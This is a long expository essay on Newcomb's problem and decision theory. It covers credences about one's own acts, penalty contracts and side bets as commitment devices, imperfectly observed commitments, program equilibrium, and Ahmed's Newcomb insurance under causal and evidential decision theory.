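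That may go too far, because neither theory needs this credence to recommend an act here. EDT uses only the chance that the box is full given each choice, and CDT ranks two-boxing higher whatever p is. Without the credence, she would lose only her estimate of how much money she will end up with. Joyce's *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) says more generally that nothing in CDT forces agents to predict their own acts. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) says that CDT does seem to require such predictions when an agent's acts are correlated with the facts that determine her payoffs. Dominance makes them unnecessary in Newcomb's problem, but many problems with a predictor have no dominant act.

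The critics mostly deny that a credence is a betting rate. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he imagines that he would be awake at 5 a.m. in a panic. The bet would interfere with the event it was about, yet it would be odd to conclude that, without the bet, he has no opinion about whether he will sleep. Joyce likewise says that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

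Rabinowicz also finds a gap in Spohn's argument, because an agent who buys the ticket may still take both boxes. Suppose she thinks there is a chance f that she will one-box once she has the ticket, and that otherwise she will take both boxes as before. The ticket is then worth f × $9,000 to her, so at f = 0.5 she should pay no more than $4,500. She will pay close to $9,000 only if she is nearly certain that she will one-box. Rabinowicz objects that Spohn can hardly assume such certainty while arguing that she can't predict what she will do.

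He then offers Spohn a better argument, which doesn't need the certainty. Before her friend arrives, the agent thinks she will probably two-box. Once she hears the offer, she expects to buy the ticket and one-box. Since the offer changes the probability, her response to it can't measure what the probability was before. But this would also apply to choices she will make next year, and Levi accepts that people can predict those. If she forgot the bet as soon as she made it, it couldn't affect what she does next year, but she has no time to forget it if she chooses her act at the same moment as the bet.

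Rabinowicz agrees with Spohn and Levi that an agent has no betting rates for the acts she is choosing between. He rejects only the further inference that she therefore has no credences about those acts.

Levi answers the point about following through. If the ticket is on offer while she deliberates, buying it and one-boxing is a single option, and it counts as an option only if she fully believes that she would carry it out if she chose it. If she has to wonder whether she would go on to one-box, she isn't deliberating about that choice. This seems right when she decides on the ticket and the boxes together. But she could buy the ticket first and choose an hour later, and then it seems reasonable for her to ask whether she will follow through.

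Rabinowicz describes an unusual bet that might measure an agent's credence without influencing her choice. Someone proposes a price for the $10,000 ticket, and she must either buy or sell it at that price, whichever the other party demands. She has no idea which it will be, so the agreement gives her no reason to choose either act. If her credence in one-boxing is 1%, she expects to lose $4,900 if she has to buy at $5,000, and $50 if she has to sell at $50. If she wants to avoid an expected loss in either case, she will agree only to a price of $100, which matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, because any hint about whether the agent will be buying or selling would give her a motive to choose one act over the other.

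He also answers Spohn's shorter argument. Even if credences about one's own acts didn't enter the final comparison, they could help someone decide which options deserve much thought. These credences also help explain decision instability, in which leaning towards any option gives the agent reason to prefer another. In Death in Damascus, a man has to choose between two towns, and he believes that Death has predicted his choice and is waiting for him there. Leaning towards either town makes him more confident that Death is in it, so he starts to prefer the other. It is hard to describe his predicament without giving him credences about where he will go.

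Hájek also objects to how these credences would change over time. On Monday, the agent might be 99% confident that she will take both boxes on Friday. If Levi is right, this credence should disappear when she starts to deliberate and reappear when she has made up her mind, even though she need not have learned anything that undermines it. Hájek adds that she usually has better evidence about her choice than onlookers do, because she can notice her own inclinations, so it would be strange if they could have a credence about it and she couldn't.

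Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. They imagine a detective who is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. Saying that she is still 75% confident would be misleading, but she has no other figure to give until she has finished. They suggest that a deliberating agent is also updating her beliefs, in this case about what she will do. They accept that one could describe the detective as keeping her old credence, flagged as under review, and they think the dispute is partly about what to call a credence.

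*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case that helps show what the ticket measures. Neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain that lets them control her thoughts, and tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts she will go for a walk, but she hasn't decided to. A decision would also have given her a view of her future, but one based on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely.

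The two-boxer's 99% is a prediction of this kind if she bases it on how people like her usually choose. When she pays $8,900 for the ticket, she is acting on a plan to one-box, and the price depends on how much the plan will earn her. The price therefore doesn't show what she believed about her choice before her friend turned up, or that she had no belief about it at all, so the ticket supports Spohn and Levi less than it first seems to.

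### Nozick's bystander

A bet by someone else doesn't have this problem. In his 1969 paper, Nozick considers a bystander who knows the predictor's record and could rationally bet, at high odds, that someone who takes both boxes will get only $1,000. If the predictor's reliability is 0.9, the bystander should pay up to $9,000 for a ticket that pays $10,000 if a two-boxer's opaque box is empty. The causal reasoner would also pay at most $9,000 for her ticket on one-boxing, but only the bystander's price reflects a credence of 0.9, because he has no control over her choice or the contents of the box, and he gets the same prize whatever she would have preferred to do.

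His bet doesn't change any of her four payoffs, so two-boxing still pays $1,000 more in each column. A causal reasoner can agree with his odds and still take both boxes, since she already expected the opaque box to be empty.

If the bystander promised her a share of his winnings, however, his bet would change her payoffs. She could also take his side of the bet herself, which would make it a bet on the predictor's accuracy.

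### Side bets with no counterparty

Schelling noticed that the house buyer might not need a third party. If he declares publicly enough that he will never pay more than $16,000, and people are bound to find out what he paid, he may be unable to pay more without an intolerable loss of prestige. The seller can't buy a release from this commitment, because nobody holds the stake. But the declaration doesn't bind the buyer if he can keep the final price secret.

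The sociologist Howard Becker used Schelling's house buyer in 1960, in *Notes on the Concept of Commitment*, to explain why people stick to a course of action. He used the term "side bet" for any case where a person's other interests come to depend on her carrying on as before. One of his examples is a man who gets a much better job offer two months after starting a new job. People distrust those who change jobs too often, so the man finds that he has staked his reputation on staying, and he turns the offer down. A pension that an employee would lose by leaving works similarly. People can make such bets without noticing, and discover them only when they think about changing course.

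An agent who has spent twenty years defending one-boxing to her colleagues may have made a side bet in Becker's sense. If they will hear about her choice, and she would pay more than $1,000 to avoid the embarrassment of taking both boxes, one-boxing dominates for her, as it does under the penalty contract. The predictor might also learn about her reputation more easily than about a private agreement with a neighbour.

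The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes side bets that need no audience, in which a person stakes her trust in her own future conduct. Someone who has resolved to give up drinking, for example, may treat tonight's drink as a precedent. If she gives in tonight, she has less reason to believe that she will hold out tomorrow, and she may lose the prospect of lasting sobriety that made holding out seem worthwhile.

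An agent who expects to meet more predictors could make the same kind of bet by resolving to one-box every time. If a later predictor is right 90% of the time, her expected payoff from it is $799,000 higher if she is going to one-box than if she is going to two-box. Taking both boxes today gains her $1,000, but she loses more than that in expectation if it lowers her chance of one-boxing next time by more than about an eighth of a percentage point and the next predictor can detect the change.

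For a causal reasoner, it matters why today's choice and the later one are connected. If giving in today would weaken her resolve before the next predictor examines her, that damage counts against giving in under CDT. But today's choice might only be evidence that her resolve was already weak, and under CDT she should then ignore that evidence, just as she should ignore what her choice indicates about the opaque box. She may find it hard to tell which of these is true, and so may Ainslie's drinker.

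## What the predictor must see and believe for a commitment to work

An agent who signs a penalty contract gets the million only if the contract changes what the predictor expects her to do. For that to happen, the predictor must learn of the contract or foresee it, the contract must still be in force when she chooses, and she must have no hidden arrangement that reverses it. Schelling set the first two requirements for the house buyer's bet. The third is needed because the predictor might read a valid contract and never find out that the agent and her neighbour have privately agreed to ignore it.

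### Tearing up the contract

Under the contract, she owes her neighbour $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The predictor has read it, expects her to take only the opaque box, and fills that box. If the contract stays in force, she will take one box and the neighbour will collect nothing, so she phones him and offers $400 to tear it up. He gains $400, and she takes both boxes and ends up with $600 more than if she had taken only the opaque box.

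A larger penalty wouldn't prevent this. The neighbour doesn't expect to collect the penalty, whether it is $2,000 or $1,000,000, so he would give up his claim for a small sum. Paying him if she one-boxes doesn't help either. Suppose she owes him $5,000 if she one-boxes and $7,000 if she two-boxes. He would refuse any offer below $5,000, but she could pay him $5,400 for a release and again come out $600 ahead. Whatever they owe each other, their combined wealth is $1,000 higher if she takes both boxes, and they can share that sum as they like.

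They would make the same deal if the opaque box were empty, since the gain doesn't depend on what is in it. A predictor that foresees the phone call therefore expects her to two-box and leaves the box empty, as it would if she had never signed. In the price formula for binding, q_b is then no higher than q_u. Being sincere when she signed doesn't help her if she will want a release later.

When the agent can't see into the opaque box, phoning to cancel the contract tempts her only if she reasons causally. A follower of EDT would regard cancelling and taking both boxes as bad news about the contents, so she would keep the contract. If both boxes are transparent and she can see the million, she has the same reason to phone as anyone else.

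A contract can be worth signing even if she will probably cancel it. Suppose that 90% of signers cancel, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time both about those who cancel and about those who don't. The chance that it expects a signer to one-box is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, against 0.1 for a committed two-boxer with no contract. The extra eight percentage points are worth $80,000, while the contract costs her $460 on average, counting the $400 fee if she cancels and the $1,000 she gives up by one-boxing if she doesn't. But the predictor has to be able to tell which signers will cancel, because one that knew only the 90% figure would expect all of them to two-box.

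### Penalties that nobody can waive

Since she and her neighbour have only $1,000 to share, anything that makes cancelling cost more than $1,000 will keep the contract in force. Schelling's idea of betting with many people does this if they are hard to find. If ten neighbours each had a separate contract with a $2,000 penalty, she would need all ten to release her, and splitting the $1,000 equally among the eleven of them would give each about $91. The deal could fail because one neighbour was away for the weekend, or because one demanded $950, knowing she needed his signature.

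She could also choose a holder that would lose by releasing her, such as a firm that makes its living from such contracts. The firm would refuse her $400 if selling a release would cost it more than $1,000 in future business. This works only if its customers would hear about the sale.

A more direct remedy is a penalty that nobody collects. She might put $2,000 into a machine that shreds the notes if she opens the transparent box, so that there is no creditor to buy off. But if the machine's builder will disable it for $300, she has the same problem she had with the neighbour. Sending someone else to the boxes raises the same difficulty. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a delegate with irreversible instructions as a device that commits a player to a strategy. If she sends her cousin with orders to take one box, the orders are irreversible only as long as she can't ring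 him to change them.

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue that a rational person can do without such devices. They compare the choice to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, yet a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit it badly, because the swing is a single movement. In their view, a rational person's states of mind cohere from the predictor's interview to the final choice, so she can reliably get the million only by being disposed to one-box and then doing so.

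The comparison to a golfer's swing may assume too much, because a golfer physically can't stop at impact, while people do sincerely resolve to do things and then change their minds. Neal stipulates that participants are free to reconsider and may reach a different conclusion. As with Burgess's advice to commit early, the resolve doesn't help if the predictor can foresee that the participant will abandon it.

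### Secret side letters

Suppose the neighbour signs the penalty contract and also a private letter promising to return the $2,000. The predictor sees only the contract. If it then predicts one-boxing with probability 0.9, she can take both boxes and average $901,000, compared with $900,000 for an honest signer.

The letter has to come from the neighbour. If her brother promised to cover the penalty instead, he would lose $2,000 so that she could gain $1,000, and together they would do better to let the contract stand. A large penalty therefore protects against her brother and the passer-by with $1,500, but not against the neighbour, who holds the contract and can return whatever he collects.

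If side letters cost nothing and the predictor can't see them, it has little reason to take any public contract seriously. Honest signers suffer too, because they can't easily prove that no letter exists.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, studied what happens when someone hires another person to play a game for her under a contract that the other players can't see. He argued that the contract can't serve as a commitment if everyone knows that the two have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an employee to act in the employer's interest. Roughly, the employer can then get her employee to do whatever suits her best, so her opponents will play as if she were there in person. Similarly, if a causal reasoner sends her cousin to the boxes with sealed instructions, the predictor will expect the instructions to be "take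 both".

But Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. An employer may write a clause only to motivate her employee or share risk with him, and it may happen to commit him in his dealings with others. For instance, a shop owner who can't tell how hard her salespeople bargain might forbid all discounts. Customers who know that such bans are common will expect to pay full price, although they have never read a salesperson's contract. Similarly, a predictor could rely on a contract it hasn't seen if the agent had good reasons to sign it that were unrelated to the boxes.

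### Seeing the commitment imperfectly

So far the predictor has either seen the contract or missed it. It might also see it with occasional errors, which sounds harmless if the errors are rare. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, claimed that even slight errors eliminate the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

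| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader chooses C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

For the leader, this is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. Whatever the follower does, he gets 1 more by choosing C than by choosing S, just as the agent always gets K more by taking the transparent box. He also gets 2 more if the follower chooses S, just as the agent gets M more if the predictor expects one-boxing. The follower wants to match the leader's choice. If they choose at the same time, both choose C and get 4. If the leader goes first and the follower sees his choice perfectly, he chooses S, she matches it, and he gets 5.

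Now suppose that the follower sees a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. There is then no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which the leader is certain to choose S. If he were certain to, the follower would know it, treat any signal of C as an error, and choose S whatever the signal. The leader could then switch to C and get 6. If neither player randomizes, then in the only equilibrium the leader chooses C and the follower ignores her signal. The leader gets 4, as if he had no chance to commit. The same holds if the signal is wrong once in a million times.

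This result depends on the restriction to players who don't randomize. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with randomizing players that stays close to the perfect-observation outcome when errors are rare. At 99% accuracy, the leader chooses S with probability 0.99. The follower then can't dismiss a signal of C as an error, since it is as likely to be true as false, and she answers it with S about 49% of the time. The leader's average payoff is 4.99, so he loses about a hundredth of the advantage.

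Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists whenever the signal is at least 75% accurate. This is also the threshold for one-boxing under EDT, 1/2 + K/(2M), when the sure sum K is 1 and the large prize M is 2. The thresholds match because in both cases the better chance of the large prize has to make up for the sure sum. With Newcomb's usual prizes, a signal that was right 50.05% of the time would be enough.

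Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium people reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. When the signal was 99% accurate, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. At 90% accuracy, the number rose from 7 to 14. The students moved away from Bagwell's prediction as they gained experience.

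*An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) suggests the opposite. It modelled several processes by which players might learn or imitate each other, and only one of them always led to the outcome with commitment. The others could lead to both players choosing C, and often that was the only outcome they led to. In one class of models, where players occasionally experiment at random, both players choose C in the long run whenever the population is larger than one divided by the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, a hundred or so players are enough. Five rounds in a lecture room may be too few to rule out this long-run outcome.

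The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's action. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing it makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if she couldn't observe it at all. If she were sure of what he had done, she wouldn't pay to check, and he would then have no reason to do it. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, however, Pelosse (2024) finds that when the second player in a contest can buy a more or less precise signal, there is an equilibrium in which the players randomize and commitment keeps its full value.

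An agent can still benefit from binding herself if the predictor simply acts on what it sees. If it mistakes sealed boxes for unsealed ones 1% of the time, and unsealed for sealed equally often, then q_b is 0.99, q_u is 0.01, and binding is worth $979,000. Bagwell's difficulty arises when the predictor is so sure of her choice beforehand that it disregards the evidence.

### Programs that read each other

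Errors of observation disappear if the other side can read the commitment itself. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), considers players who each submit a computer program to a machine that runs it. Each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program equilibrium* (2011), trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credit Tennenholtz with developing it formally.

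His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the two programs are identical and otherwise defects, both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched can get at most the payoff for mutual defection. So neither gains by changing his program.

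Tennenholtz extends this to games with any number of players. If everyone submits a suitable program, the players can reach any combination of payoffs that some set of strategies produces, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on him. The programs punish any player whose program has a different text.

These programs meet all the requirements for a commitment. The other side can read them, the players can't revise them after submission, and a secret promise to act differently has no effect because the machine carries out the program. The weakness in the prisoner's dilemma is that only the programs' text is compared. A program that behaves identically but has one line written differently counts as a different program, so the players must somehow settle on the same text.

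The predictor in Newcomb's problem has an easier task, since only it needs to read a program. If the agent handed over a program that always takes only the opaque box, the predictor could read it and put the million in that box. Human agents don't have a readable program, so the predictor has to predict their choice some other way.

### Records and simulations

Neal describes two ways a predictor might work, one of which is to sort people into categories and forecast that each person will choose what most people in their category have chosen before. In a story by Viger and colleagues, an oracle called Cassandra asks only whether someone studies philosophy, and she is right 99% of the time. Neal imagines that the student she questions used to be a military intelligence officer. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without knowing what the former intelligence officers among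 them will do.

Someone with an unusual contract is in the same position. If one participant in a thousand has signed a penalty contract, the predictor could be wrong about all of them and lose at most a tenth of a percentage point in overall accuracy. Even if it has a copy of her contract, it may have no category for people who have signed one. In that case it will treat her like any other philosophy student and leave the box empty.

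The problem would go away if enough people signed. Suppose the first hundred signers all take one box, most of them find it empty, and the predictor learns that signers one-box. Together they have given up $100,000 to provide the data, and the next two-boxer to sign could gain $799,000 on average. But none of the hundred had a causal reason to sign that early unless somebody paid them. An agent who expects to face such a predictor should choose a standard contract that many others have signed rather than a clever one of her own.

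Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. Such a predictor needs no records of other signers, but it would have to simulate the participant's surroundings as well, perhaps even the coins she flips. If she is going to sign a contract, the simulated participant therefore signs it too. If she is going to phone her neighbour and ask to be released from the contract, the simulation has to include the neighbour, whom the predictor may never have examined. A machine that shreds banknotes is easier to simulate, which is another reason to prefer a penalty that nobody can waive.

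If having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulated participant would be conscious. Neal concludes that she couldn't tell whether she was the simulation or the original, and that CDT would then recommend one-boxing. The same reasoning applies to the phone call. If she is the simulation, cancelling the contract causes the predictor to leave the real box empty. Suppose her credence that she is the simulation is s, and she cares about the original's winnings as if they were her own. Keeping the contract gains sM and costs (1 − s)K, so she should keep it if s is more than about one in a thousand. But with s that high she hardly needs the contract, because she already has a causal reason to one-box.

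### Contracts signed after the forecast

If the predictor can foresee that the agent will sign a contract, she doesn't need to sign it before the predictor fills the box. Whether signing it afterward is worth anything to her depends on her decision theory.

Suppose she intends to one-box but thinks there is a 30% chance that she will take both boxes on impulse. The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice she makes. After it has filled the boxes, her neighbour offers her a free penalty contract that would make her certain to one-box. Under CDT, signing lowers her expected winnings by $300, because it can't change what is in the boxes and it removes a 30% chance of taking the extra $1,000. This loss is the same whether or not the predictor knew that the offer was coming.

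Under EDT, the contract's value depends on whether the predictor foresees it. If the predictor foresees contracts as well as it foresees everything else, the million is 90% likely to be there if she signs, and she expects $900,000. If she doesn't sign, she expects 0.7 × $900,000 + 0.3 × $101,000 = $660,300, so the contract is worth $239,700 to her. If the predictor instead measured only her impulses and knew nothing about the neighbour, the chance that the box is full is 0.66 whether she signs or not, because a choice that the contract forces on her is no evidence about what the predictor measured. A follower of EDT then also values the contract at minus $300.

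A convinced two-boxer gets no benefit from a late offer that the predictor knows about, because the predictor also knows that she will refuse it. She could avoid this problem by irrevocably authorizing her neighbour, before the forecast, to sign the contract for her next week. The contract would be signed after the forecast, but she would have committed herself before it. Under CDT, that authorization is worth as much as the locksmith's seal.

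### Predictors with aims of their own

The usual predictor fills the box according to a rule and has no aims of its own. A predictor with aims may choose whether to look at the agent and how to respond to what it sees.

Suppose the predictor wants only to be right and detects a sealed box with 99% accuracy. It is then in the position of Bagwell's follower. In the equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the agent leaves the transparent box unsealed and gets $1,000. In the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, she seals the transparent box 99% of the time, the predictor nearly always fills the opaque box even when the seal seems to be missing, and she gets about $999,990 on average.

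*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies predictors that have money at stake and must pay to predict. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the company cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told the system to cheat, it takes all $150,000. Without any way to check, Alice expects the company to cheat and keeps her money in the bank. The company then shares part of the system's code, so she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do. The system can't react to being simulated.

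Keeping her money in the bank remains an equilibrium, but there is now a better one. In it the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the company blindly. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. The company can't be perfectly honest in this equilibrium, because Alice would then stop paying for simulations and the company would be tempted to cheat. If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6. That rate keeps the company indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the price doesn't affect the company's payoffs.

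If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it, and the company could commit itself by choosing what the system will do. An agent whose predictor always examines her is in the same position as the company. Kovařík and colleagues show that being able to simulate can leave the predicting player worse off. In one game, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if simulation is impossible. If simulation is free, the other player can commit to a different action, knowing that the simulator will see it and respond, and the simulator then gets 1 while the other player gets 2. A predictor in this position would rather be unable to look, and might refuse to read the agent's contract. In other games simulation leaves both players worse off, for example when they can cooperate only if the simulated player has some privacy.

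A predictor that pays the million out of its own pocket has a further motive to interfere. If it must fill the box whenever it expects one-boxing, it could offer the neighbour $5,000, before making its forecast, to release the agent from her contract, as Schelling's seller might buy off the house buyer's third party. The agent would then take both boxes, and the predictor could correctly expect this and keep its million. The agent and her neighbour had only $1,000 to gain from a release, but this predictor would pay up to nearly $1,000,000 for one, so a neighbour who would refuse $400 from the agent might well accept the predictor's offer.

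## Bets on whether the prediction is right

A penalty contract makes two-boxing expensive whatever the predictor has forecast. A bet that the prediction is right rewards the agent for doing what the predictor expected, so it gives her a reason to one-box only if she thinks the predictor expected her to.

### An even-money bet that the prediction is right

Suppose the predictor has filled the boxes, and a friend with a low opinion of predictors offers her an even-money bet before she chooses. She wins a sum s if the prediction is right and pays s if it is wrong. The payoffs become:

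| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | M + s | −s |
| She takes both boxes | M + K − s | K + s |

If the predictor expected two-boxing, taking both boxes pays K + 2s more than taking one. If it expected one-boxing, the difference is K − 2s, which is negative when s is more than K/2. With $1,000 in the transparent box, any stake above $500 stops two-boxing from being dominant.

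CDT now has to use her credence p that the predictor expected one-boxing. One-boxing gains her 2s − K if it did and costs her 2s + K if it didn't, so she should one-box when

p(2s − K) > (1 − p)(2s + K)

This rearranges to p > 1/2 + K/(4s). With a stake of $1,000, p has to be above 0.75, and with $10,000, above 0.525. The threshold stays above one half however large the stake is. The million doesn't affect the threshold, because her choice doesn't affect whether it is in the box.

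Her value of p depends on what she expects to do. With a reliability of 0.9 and a stake of $1,000, p is 0.9 if she is sure that she will one-box, and one-boxing is worth $900,800 against $900,200 for two-boxing. If she is sure that she will two-box, p is 0.1, and two-boxing is worth $101,800 against $99,200 for one-boxing. In both cases, CDT recommends the choice she already expects to make. Since p can't rise above 0.9, CDT can recommend one-boxing only if the stake is above $625. Between $500 and $625, two-boxing isn't dominant, but CDT still recommends it however sure she is that she will one-box.

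A convinced two-boxer can therefore accept the bet, take both boxes as before and gain $800 on average. A follower of EDT also gains $800 on average, and she keeps one-boxing because the bet is worth the same to her whichever choice she makes.

The bet is more useful to a causal reasoner who wants to form an intention to one-box and accepts the bet before the predictor examines her. Without a bet, as with Burgess's advice to commit early, she can foresee that she will have reason to abandon the intention. If she expects to one-box, she is confident that the box is full. With $1,000 at stake, one-boxing is then $600 better than taking both, so she has reason to keep the intention. A predictor that knows about the bet has some reason to trust her.

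This bet is weaker than a penalty contract, which gives her a reason to one-box even if she has been wavering. With the bet, that reason disappears if her credence that she will one-box falls below about 81%. A $10,000 stake lowers the threshold to 53%. She also needs a friend who underrates the predictor, since he loses $800 on average. He may also be glad to cancel the bet.

### An even-money bet that the prediction is wrong

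If she takes the other side of the bet, every s in the table changes sign. Two-boxing is better by K + 2s if the predictor expected one-boxing, and one-boxing is better by 2s − K if it expected two-boxing. CDT recommends one-boxing when p is below 1/2 − K/(4s), which is 0.25 for a $1,000 stake.

With the same predictor, if an agent is sure that she will two-box, p is 0.1 and one-boxing looks $600 better. If she becomes sure that she will one-box instead, p rises to 0.9 and two-boxing looks $2,600 better. Whichever choice she leans towards, the other looks better, which is the decision instability found in Death in Damascus. If the predictor were perfect, any stake above K/2 would produce this instability. At a reliability of 0.9, the stake has to be above $625, because with smaller stakes two-boxing looks better even to someone sure that she will two-box.

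When her credence that she will one-box is about 19%, p is 0.25 and the two choices look equally good. She then has no reason to revise her credence, but also no reason to prefer either choice. A follower of EDT doesn't have this problem. The bet costs her $800 on average whichever choice she makes, so it doesn't affect her decision, and she one-boxes.

An agent offered an even-money bet against a predictor that is right nine times in ten can decline it. In Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, however, the agent must bet on whether the prediction is right, and the odds are better for betting that it is wrong.

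### Newcomb insurance

The problem comes from section 7.4.3 of Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Weirich (2015), in a review with the same title, describes the book as a defence of EDT and a criticism of the arguments for CDT.

In the first stage, the agent takes one box or both. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. In the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, while betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. She knows from the start that she will have to bet.

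Both bets are fair if the predictor's reliability is 0.75. At 0.9, betting "right" gains $15 on average and betting "wrong" loses $15. Combining the two stages gives four strategies:

| Strategy | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $100 + $25 = $125 | $0 − $75 = −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
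| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $100 + $75 = $175 | $0 − $25 = −$25 |

The name comes from the second and third rows, where the payoff is the same whatever the predictor expected. Someone who takes one box and bets "wrong" has insured herself against finding it empty.

Taking two boxes and betting "wrong" beats taking one box and betting "right" by $50 in both columns, and taking one box and betting "wrong" beats taking two boxes and betting "right" by the same amount. This is because the strategies in each pair make the same bet about the opaque box at different odds. For example, someone who takes one box and bets "right" and someone who takes both and bets "wrong" are both betting that the opaque box is full, but the first risks $75 to win $25, while the second risks $25 to win $75.

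### Choosing one stage at a time

Once the agent has chosen her boxes, she can no longer affect whether the predictor was right, so under both CDT and EDT she should bet "right" whenever the reliability is above 0.75. A causal reasoner who decides one stage at a time therefore ends up with one of the two dominated strategies, whichever boxes she takes.

Which one she ends up with depends on how she makes the first choice, and Ahmed considers two methods. A myopic chooser picks the complete strategy that looks best to her now and takes its first step, without considering whether she will still want to take the second. A sophisticated chooser works out what she will do at the second stage, then picks the best first step given that.

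The sophisticated chooser foresees that she will bet "right". Taking both boxes will then pay $25 for certain, and taking one will pay $125 or lose $75, so she takes one box if p is above 0.5. Her position is the same as with an even-money $50 bet that the prediction is right when K is zero, and her first inclination again reinforces itself. At a reliability of 0.9, a one-boxer expects $105 and a two-boxer gets $25, and each thinks switching would leave her worse off.

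The myopic chooser considers only the two strategies that end in a bet on "wrong", because they dominate the others. Taking one box and betting on "wrong" pays $75, and taking two boxes and betting on "wrong" pays $200p − $25 on average, so she takes both boxes if p is above 0.5. At any p, she makes the opposite choice from the sophisticated chooser.

Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the predictor expected one-boxing. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" then has an expected value of $135 for her, so she takes both boxes. After taking them, she is 90% confident that the predictor expected two-boxing, so she bets "right". She leaves with $25, but taking one box and betting "wrong" would have paid her $75 whatever the prediction was.

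### The charge that one could have done better

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem argue that a one-boxer could have done better, since taking both boxes would have paid her $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Ahmed tries to undermine this argument. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz reconstructs Ahmed's reasoning using two principles. The first forbids choosing an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off, and the second extends this to sequences of acts. Ahmed holds that any reason to accept the first principle is also a reason to accept the second. CDT violates the second in Newcomb insurance, so he concludes that the first is "completely unmotivated".

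Newcomb insurance doesn't favour EDT directly. A follower of EDT takes one box and bets "right", and could have had $50 more by doing the opposite at both stages. Ahmed accepts this and claims only that the same objection applies to both theories, so it can't be a reason to prefer CDT.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, goes further and argues that CDT is wrong because it leads to a guaranteed loss in some multi-stage problems. When a causal reasoner chooses an act, she ignores the evidence the act gives about things it doesn't cause. After she has acted, she uses that evidence in her next decision.

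Psycho Insurance, a related case from Ahmed's book, helps show how such a loss could arise. As Schwarz describes it, pressing a button costs the agent $1 if the predictor expected her to press it and pays her $1 if it didn't. She can then bet that the prediction was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Ahmed assumes that she should accept this bet. If she has pressed the button, she then loses $0.50 whatever the predictor expected, when she could have done nothing and lost nothing. A sophisticated causal reasoner could take this loss if she began by expecting to press the button, because she would then expect to lose $1.50 on the bet if she didn't press it.

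In reply to Ahmed, Schwarz denies that the two principles have the same motivation. Under the principle about single acts, an agent should make the most of her present situation, in which she controls only her present act. He thinks she should treat her later acts like those of another person. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but that doesn't show that either chose badly, since neither could bring about mutual cooperation alone.

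The two strategies in each pair differ at both stages, which supports his reply. Someone carrying out "one box, bet right" can't turn it into "two boxes, bet wrong" by changing only her first act, because she would still bet "right" afterwards and get $25. By the second stage, it is too late to take both boxes. So she could not have collected the extra $50 by changing her act at just one stage.

Schwarz admits that it remains puzzling why the agent should bet "right" if she decides in two steps and "wrong" if she decides on everything at once. Nothing important seems to happen between the two steps. She wants the same thing throughout and learns only which boxes she has taken, which she already expected. He attributes the difference to a kind of control that she has when she makes both decisions together but lacks when she makes them one after the other.

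### Why controlling both stages can make her worse off

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, argues that this extra control can do harm. He adds a third option at the first stage, tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land.

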